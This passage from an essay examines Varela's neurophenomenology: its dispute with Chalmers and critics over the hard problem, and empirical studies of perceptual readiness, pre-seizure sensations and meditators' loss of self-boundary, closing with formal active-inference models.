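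The hypothesis is closer still to Chalmers's principle of structural coherence, which states that the structure of experience matches the structure of awareness, his term for the information available for report and for controlling behaviour. If orange looks more like red than like blue, the information a person uses to sort colours will also place orange closer to red. Varela calls the principle correct but "fatally incomplete", because Chalmers gives no method for finding the structure of experience and treats experience as something added to the physical world. The complaint about method was fair in 1996, but a year later Chalmers wrote that researchers would have to catalogue and systematise the data of experience, and that this needs "patient attention". The two therefore differ little on this point.

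Mathematics offers the best prospect of going beyond correlations between experience and brain activity. Varela and Thompson link the two through formal models from dynamical systems theory, which describes how systems change over time. They call this "criss-crossing" the explanatory gap rather than closing it. Lutz and Thompson hope for descriptions of experience precise enough to express in predictive equations, which researchers could then translate into properties of brain activity. With such a model, a researcher could use brain recordings to predict a feature of experience that nobody had reported, then ask subjects to look for it. In 2003 this was a long-term aim. Varela and Thompson concede that the evidence on neural synchrony in people was only correlative, because nobody had shown that altering synchrony changes behaviour or consciousness.

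The philosopher Robert Rupert, in *Embodiment, Consciousness, and Neurophenomenology*, doubts that researchers should expect the structure of experience to match the structure of brain activity. Some effects resemble their causes, as the impression in wax resembles the seal, but others, such as explosions, do not. Until scientists know how the brain produces experience, they cannot tell which kind of effect it is. Varela could answer that he wants researchers to discover the correspondences, not presume them. But if the structures may differ, a mismatch alone is not evidence against a neural theory, and Varela's demand that such theories be tested against experience is much weaker. Without a working mathematical model, mutual constraint is a useful, disciplined way to find and improve correlations, but Varela claims more for it than that.

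### Whether this is a remedy for the hard problem

Chalmers replied in 1997 that he was not sure why Varela thought they disagreed. He saw the main difference as "one of emphasis", since Varela stresses the data of experience and he stresses the systematic relations between those data and physical processes. He suspected that Varela had taken the "extra ingredient" to be something more reductive than he meant, which was experience itself, and Varela already accepted that experience is irreducible. Chalmers added that if Varela doubted that simple laws connect the two domains, he had given no reasons. He called the programme "eminently sensible" and said that the test would be whether it produced detailed results. He did not think phenomenology could solve the hard problem by itself, because it describes what a theory has to explain but leaves largely open what experience ultimately is.

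Chalmers is right that the method leaves his question unanswered. Varela would reply that the question needs reframing, and Chalmers does not discuss that.

Rupert is much less sympathetic, and sees two options for neurophenomenologists. The first is to treat experiences themselves as data, assume that trained people describe them accurately, or give first-person reports more weight than other evidence. He thinks any of these abandons the publicly observable data on which science depends, and tacitly assumes dualism. The second is to treat the reports as one more stream of data, alongside reaction times and brain recordings. He calls this a "Methodological Tweak", which is respectable science but deals only with the easy problems, and he thinks the published experiments support nothing stronger. He compares the demand that science respect phenomenological descriptions to a Christian's demand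 that every theory of cognition include God.

Comparing the phenomenologist to the Christian is unfair, because the Christian insists on a particular explanation, whereas the phenomenologist describes what a theory of consciousness is supposed to explain. Varela also gives phenomenology and cognitive science equal status, so he does not let reports of experience overrule the science. But Rupert asks what should happen if the best cognitive science shows that phenomenological descriptions are misleading by-products of the processes behind them. If the constraint is mutual, cognitive science must sometimes overrule the descriptions, and Varela does not say when.

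Lutz and Thompson defend a more modest aim. They use "explanatory gap" for the problem of how to relate accounts of experience to accounts of the brain, and "hard problem" for the metaphysical question of whether experience can be derived from physical nature. They want to bridge the gap without reducing either side to the other, and they say they have proposed a programme for doing so but have not yet done it. They read Varela as never having tried to solve the hard problem on its own terms, because its opposition between a subjective mind and an objective nature is part of the trouble. This makes the programme easier to defend, but it also makes "remedy for the hard problem" a misleading description of it, at least for readers who use "hard problem" as Chalmers does.

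The philosopher Michel Bitbol defends the title of Varela's paper. In *Neurophenomenology, an Ongoing Practice of/in Consciousness* (2012), he denies that Varela was an idealist, a dualist or an identity theorist, and describes a "Varelian stance" in which the hard problem does not arise. His reason, given in *The Tangled Dialectic of Body and Consciousness* (2021), is that people can explain things only because they already have experiences in which evidence and arguments appear to them. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to treat experience as one more thing to explain. Even a brain scan is something a scientist sees, so in his view mutual constraints hold between two regions of experience, the objects that people stabilise within it and the wider field of what they live through. He says researchers cannot appreciate this through new arguments alone and have to change their own way of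 experiencing.

Bitbol's reading takes seriously Varela's claim that all inquiry starts from lived experience, which Lutz and Thompson leave in the background. But experience could still depend on brains even though people know about brains only through experience. An anaesthetic that acts on the brain takes experience away, and it is reasonable to ask why. Bitbol answers that the correlation between brain and experience itself appears within experience. He admits that this description does not satisfy the wish for an explanation, and that other philosophers ignore the proposal or consider it a dodge. People who adopt the stance may stop asking Chalmers's question, but the proposal gives others no new reason to think the question is confused.

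Varela warned readers not to expect "completely new insights into empirical mechanisms". He said the main strength of his approach was to give an account of the mind in which people could recognise their own experience. The warning is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's demand for detailed results and with Varela's own rule about validation. If descriptions of experience can help confirm or reject a neurobiological proposal, using them should sometimes change what scientists believe about the brain. Lutz and Thompson dropped the warning and promised that first-person data would "uncover new third-person data" about the processes crucial for consciousness, a promise that experimenters can test.

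## How the method has been carried out

Lutz and Thompson promised that the method would produce new third-person data. They illustrated this with an experiment that Lutz, Jean-Philippe Lachaux, Jacques Martinerie and Varela published in 2002, a year after Varela's death. It is the most discussed example of the method.

### The 2002 experiment

When a neuroscientist shows someone the same picture many times, the person's brain responds differently each time. Researchers usually treat this variation as noise and average it away. Lutz and Thompson think much of it comes from changes in the person, such as how attentive she is or whether her mind has wandered. The experimenters wanted to know whether people's descriptions of these changes could help explain the variation.

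The experimenters used patterns of random dots in which a three-dimensional shape appears once the viewer fuses the slightly different images reaching her two eyes. Four subjects first trained by doing the task repeatedly and describing their experience after each trial. Some already knew the cycle of suspension, redirection and receptivity, and the experimenters guided the others through it with open questions, such as what they had felt before and after the image appeared. One subject described a growing expectation of nothing in particular, then a feeling of confirmation without surprise. The subjects used such descriptions to work out stable categories for their own experience.

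Each trial of the recording session then had four steps, while electrodes on the scalp recorded the subject's brain activity (an electroencephalogram, or EEG):

1. The subject looked for seven seconds at a dot pattern with no depth in it.
2. The pattern changed to one that contained a hidden shape.
3. She pressed a button as soon as the shape had fully emerged.
4. She briefly reported her experience, using the categories from her training.

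The researchers sorted the trials by how prepared the subject had felt. In "steady readiness" she was present and responded at once. In "fragmented readiness" she had tried to prepare, but tiredness or inner speech got in the way, and the shape surprised her a little. In "unreadiness" the shape interrupted her in the middle of a thought. Two subjects became distracted spontaneously and two distracted themselves on purpose, for example by fantasising, so the researchers analysed the two kinds of distraction separately. One subject also recognised a state of open attention without active preparation, and the researchers put those trials in their own group.

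The categories therefore came partly from the researchers. The subjects supplied the descriptions, but the researchers chose to sort by degree of preparation because it was common to all four subjects. The researchers set aside finer distinctions that individual subjects had found, such as how the shape unfolded.

Lutz and Thompson give detailed figures for one subject, who had 154 trials of steady readiness and 38 of spontaneous unreadiness. He pressed the button after 300 milliseconds on average when ready and 600 when distracted. In the ready trials, synchrony arose between frontal electrodes before the shape appeared and on average lasted throughout the trial. The distracted trials showed no stable pattern beforehand. When the shape appeared, activity at the front and back of the head became widely desynchronized, and frontal synchrony developed only slowly. The subject had described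 a feeling of continuity in the ready trials and a break in the distracted ones.

In all four subjects, fast oscillations (30 to 70 cycles per second) grew stronger before the shape appeared, but only in the prepared trials. Otherwise, the patterns varied widely between subjects in location, frequency and timing. But each subject's pattern recurred over several days. One subject's frontal electrodes showed the same rise at 36 cycles per second and fall between 44 and 64 in three recordings, of 59, 60 and 35 trials. This subject reported being less focused in the third recording than in the second, so the pattern seems to be only a rough indicator of readiness.

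A simple calculation shows what sorting gains. Suppose, to use invented proportions, that a person is ready in 60% of trials and distracted in 40%, with the reaction times given above:

0.6 × 300 ms + 0.4 × 600 ms = 420 ms

Pooling the trials would give an average of 420 milliseconds, which is typical of neither state. With the real subject's 154 and 38 trials, the average would be about 360 milliseconds, close enough to the ready trials that the distracted ones could go unnoticed. Pooling the EEG would make the frontal synchrony look weaker by including trials that lacked it.

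Four people are too few to support a general claim about readiness, especially since their brain patterns differed widely. The timing of the reports is also a weakness, because subjects gave them after pressing the button, when they already knew whether the shape had surprised them and perhaps how fast they had been. Someone could call herself "unready" because she had just been slow, without remembering anything about the seven seconds before. If her earlier brain state had made her slow, her report would still match the recording. Researchers could check this by sorting the trials by reaction time alone and seeing whether the reports add anything.

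The results are also correlations, and the constraint ran mainly from experience to the brain. The researchers used the reports to divide up the EEG, but nothing in the EEG led a subject to revise a category. Lutz (2002), in *Toward a neurophenomenology as an account of generative passages*, calls the strategy "a fruitful heuristic", but Varela's rule about validation requires more than that. The experiment goes a little way towards meeting the rule, because the idea that synchrony reflects readiness would have been weakened if ready and distracted trials had looked alike.

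### Sensations before epileptic seizures

In 2002, Michel Le Van Quyen and Claire Petitmengin described an attempt to work in the return direction, using brain recordings to guide the study of experience. Their Paris group continued the work for several years. EEG recordings from people with epilepsy had shown that before a seizure, neurons around the place where it will start fall out of synchrony. The recordings could not show whether patients feel anything at that stage, so the researchers interviewed them. Berkovich-Ohana, Dor-Ziderman and colleagues (2020), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Neurophenomenology*, report that all nine patients had auras, which are sensations belonging to the seizure itself, and that six also had earlier symptoms. Patients had often had these earlier symptoms without noticing them.

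Froese and Sykes report in *The pragmatics, embodiment, and efficacy of lived experience* that patients described sensations that began hours before a seizure, although researchers had assumed that the loss of synchrony begins about five minutes before. The group then reanalysed recordings from electrodes inside the skull and found that the loss of synchrony began around five hours before.

Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues emphasise that discovering the neural change helped the researchers refine their account of the symptoms and of what patients do to ward off a seizure, whereas Froese and Sykes emphasise that the patients' reports guided the analysis of the brain data. Both reviews can be right, since the recordings prompted the interviews and the interviews prompted a second look at the recordings. But in the clearest correction, from five minutes to five hours, the patients' reports changed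 the analysis of the brain data. This work is the closest anyone has come to the circulation Varela wanted. It also has a practical use, because a patient who recognises the early signs can get to a safe place.

The evidence also depends on patients' memories. Someone who has just had a seizure may remember an ordinary headache from that morning as a warning. To rule this out, patients would have to note such sensations as they occur, and researchers would have to count how often no seizure follows.

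### The boundary between self and world

Berkovich-Ohana's group in Israel has worked for more than a decade with meditators who say that the felt boundary between themselves and the world can weaken or disappear. Dor-Ziderman, Ataria and colleagues (2016), in *Self-specific processing in the meditating brain*, studied a 64-year-old man with more than 20,000 hours of practice. He could enter three states on demand: an ordinary sense of boundary, a weakened one, and none. The researchers interviewed him and identified nine features of experience that faded along with the boundary, including the sense of time, of location and of being in control. Two of the nine, bodily feelings and a sense of touching and being touched, never quite disappeared.

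The man then lay in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner, which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. A recorded voice told him when to change state. He held each state for a minute, in the same order, and went through the series four times. Because he had described a gradual change, the researchers looked for brain activity that rose or fell steadily over the three states. They found it in beta (mid-frequency) oscillations in the medial parietal cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction. Other research links the right temporo-parietal junction to the feeling of being one with one's body. They partly confirmed the result in older recordings of ten meditators who had entered similar states.

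Dor-Ziderman and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order is a fault in the design. They kept it because random changes made the states harder to produce. They also reanalysed the data by order of presentation, which can reveal a drift over the session but probably not a change that recurs within each three-minute round. The meditator was a co-author of the paper but took no part in forming the hypotheses or analysing the data.

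Fynn-Mathis Trautwein and colleagues later compared states with and without the boundary in 46 meditators. Lutz, Abdoun and colleagues describe the results in *An Overview of Neurophenomenological Approaches to Meditation*. The researchers interviewed each participant and combined five closely related features into a score for how deeply the boundary had dissolved. Higher scores went with larger changes in brain activity, and people with the most complete dissolution showed a marked drop in beta power in the posterior medial cortex. A standard questionnaire on the same subject did not correlate with the brain data. This is good evidence that a careful interview can pick up differences in experience that are related to brain activity and that a questionnaire misses.

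According to *Decoding the Self* (2025), both studies found that beta power fell most at 27 cycles per second. *Decoding the Self* uses MEG to predict which state a meditator is in from single trials. If such predictions were reliable, a researcher could use them to question an individual report, for example if a meditator said that the boundary had gone but the recording suggested it had not. But such a method has to be trained on recordings that researchers have already labelled according to what the meditator was told to do or reported, so it cannot show that those labels were right.

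In both boundary studies, descriptions of experience guided the analysis of the brain. Lutz and colleagues cite another of the group's experiments as an example of guidance in the other direction. Some people find the loss of boundaries blissful and others frightening, and the researchers suspected that the difference depends on how far a person accepts death. The meditators came back and saw pictures of their own face and of another person's, with words about death in the background. In an earlier experiment with other participants, the brain's extra response to one's own face had weakened when such words appeared. The researchers took this as a sign of denial, as if the brain treated death as something that happens to others. The meditators' response did not weaken. Those who responded more strongly to their own face than to the other face had also described the loss of boundaries as more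 pleasant, but not as deeper.

This finding might explain why people's experiences differ, but nobody revised a description because of it. The finding also relies on the large inference that a brain response about a quarter of a second after a person sees a picture indicates acceptance of death.

Neurofeedback is closer to what Varela meant. In a study by Kathleen Garrison and colleagues, described by Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues, meditators could compare their experience as it happened with a live graph of activity in their own posterior cingulate cortex, part of a network that is active when people think about themselves. Activity fell when their awareness was undistracted and effortless, and rose when they were distracted or trying hard. A meditator who sees the line rise has a reason to reexamine a moment she had thought was calm. But she may also learn what the line is supposed to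 mean and describe her experience to match.

### How much of the programme researchers have carried out

In 2020 Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues wrote that many authors had praised Varela's programme but far fewer had managed to carry it out. They listed about thirty papers with empirical work, on topics including hypnosis, pain, dreaming and simulated space travel. Outside their own group, they knew of only one body of work, the seizure research, that had completed the last stage, in which researchers use the enriched brain analysis to re-examine the descriptions of experience.

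Part of the reason is practical. An interview about one moment can produce a rich description, but it takes a skilled interviewer a long time to conduct and analyse, and brain recordings usually require many trials and many people. Researchers who want numbers therefore fall back on ratings and questionnaires, which fix the categories in advance, as the introspectionist laboratories did. Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues call the interview data "thick" and the ratings and questionnaires "thin", and recommend alternating between them.

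More recent tools are meant to get more out of limited data. Lutz's group in Lyon trained 53 experienced meditators for an hour and a half to use a detailed questionnaire, then had them fill it in repeatedly over a ten-day retreat. According to their answers, attention became steadier early on, whereas equanimity changed only later. The answers also showed that five people were struggling, especially near the end, which a group average would have hidden.

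Froese and Sykes set a higher standard in their review of four cases. They find three commitments in Varela's work: to examine experience rigorously, to study the brain as part of a living body that acts in the world, and to accept that experience itself affects the brain and body. No study they know of combines all three. The seizure research meets the first, as does a study of five people who relived a near-death experience under hypnosis. Research on psychedelics and meditation has begun to address the other two.

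Froese and Sykes's remaining case is a 2020 study of schizophrenia by Barnaby Nelson and colleagues, whose ideas came from existing phenomenological accounts of the illness. Nelson's team expected patients' disturbed sense of self to go with a tendency to find ordinary things unusually significant. They found no such relation, and suggested that this tendency may have more to do with a disturbed experience of the world. This is a clear example of measurements leading researchers to change a phenomenological account, although Froese and Sykes do not present it as the return direction.

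Nearly all this research concerns unusual states, which makes it hard to compare with the rest of neuroscience. Froese and Sykes suggest returning to ordinary perception, as in the 2002 experiment, but with subjects who move about and make decisions while wearing mobile EEG equipment. That would be a useful test of the method. Their third commitment is much harder to test, because any experiment that changes a person's experience presumably also changes her brain, so the result would not show which change made the difference. This commitment is also not among the four steps Varela used to summarize his argument in 1996.

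### A formal model as the link

Varela hoped for a mathematical link between experience and the brain, which he called a "generative passage". In 2022 Maxwell Ramstead and colleagues proposed an approach of this kind, computational phenomenology, which Lutz and colleagues explain in their overview.

It uses generative models, which describe how hidden causes produce observations and so allow someone to infer the cause from the observation. An oval patch of light, for example, may come from the round rim of a cup seen at an angle. According to a theory known as active inference, living things embody models of this sort. They revise their beliefs, or act on their surroundings, so as to keep a quantity called free energy low:

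F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation and s its possible causes. The term q(s) is the system's current belief about the causes, and p(s | o) is the belief it ought to have given the observation. D measures how far apart these two beliefs are and is never negative. The last term, −ln p(o), is larger the more surprising the observation is. A system that revises its belief to lower F therefore brings that belief closer to the correct one.

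Ramstead and colleagues match these terms to Husserl's. The observation corresponds to the raw material of sensation, the inference to the act of perceiving, and the inferred cause to the object as the person experiences it. On this account, seeing a round cup is the result of an inference from an oval patch. But they worked from Husserl's published analyses, without trained subjects, and deliberately did not address how the model relates to the brain.

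Lars Sandved-Smith and colleagues developed what they call deep computational neurophenomenology. Their model has a second layer that makes inferences about how the first is working. When a person's mind wanders, the first layer represents the content of her thoughts, and the second represents that her attention has left the task. The researchers intend this structure to model what a trained subject does when she turns her attention from an object to her experience of it.

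The model is linked to the brain through the idea that one set of internal states has two descriptions, as physical activity that changes over time and as the beliefs which that activity encodes. A subject's report is evidence of how her beliefs changed, and the researchers use the model to predict her brain activity from those changes. They also use a recording of her brain activity to predict her beliefs, and therefore what she should find if she examines her experience. The researchers and the subject compare the predictions with what they find, adjust the model and repeat the process.

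Lutz and colleagues suggest applying this to a 2024 experiment on binocular rivalry by Katyal and others, in which one of the two pictures was more enticing. The enticing picture usually dominates. Experienced meditators reduced its advantage when they regarded what they saw as a passing mental event, but novices did not. A model fitted to the reports and the EEG together might explain how the meditators did this, but it is only a proposal so far.

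A fitted model would improve on the 2002 experiment, because it would make predictions about experience that could turn out wrong. But it would not show that a belief, in the model's sense, is an experience. The mathematics applies to self-organising systems in general, some of which may experience nothing. Grush made much the same objection to Varela's account of retention. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Miguel Aguilera and others also argue that active inference is incompatible with Varela's view that the mind arises from an organism's activity in its surroundings. Lutz and colleagues do not answer these critics in detail, and describe the new approach as "still in its infancy".
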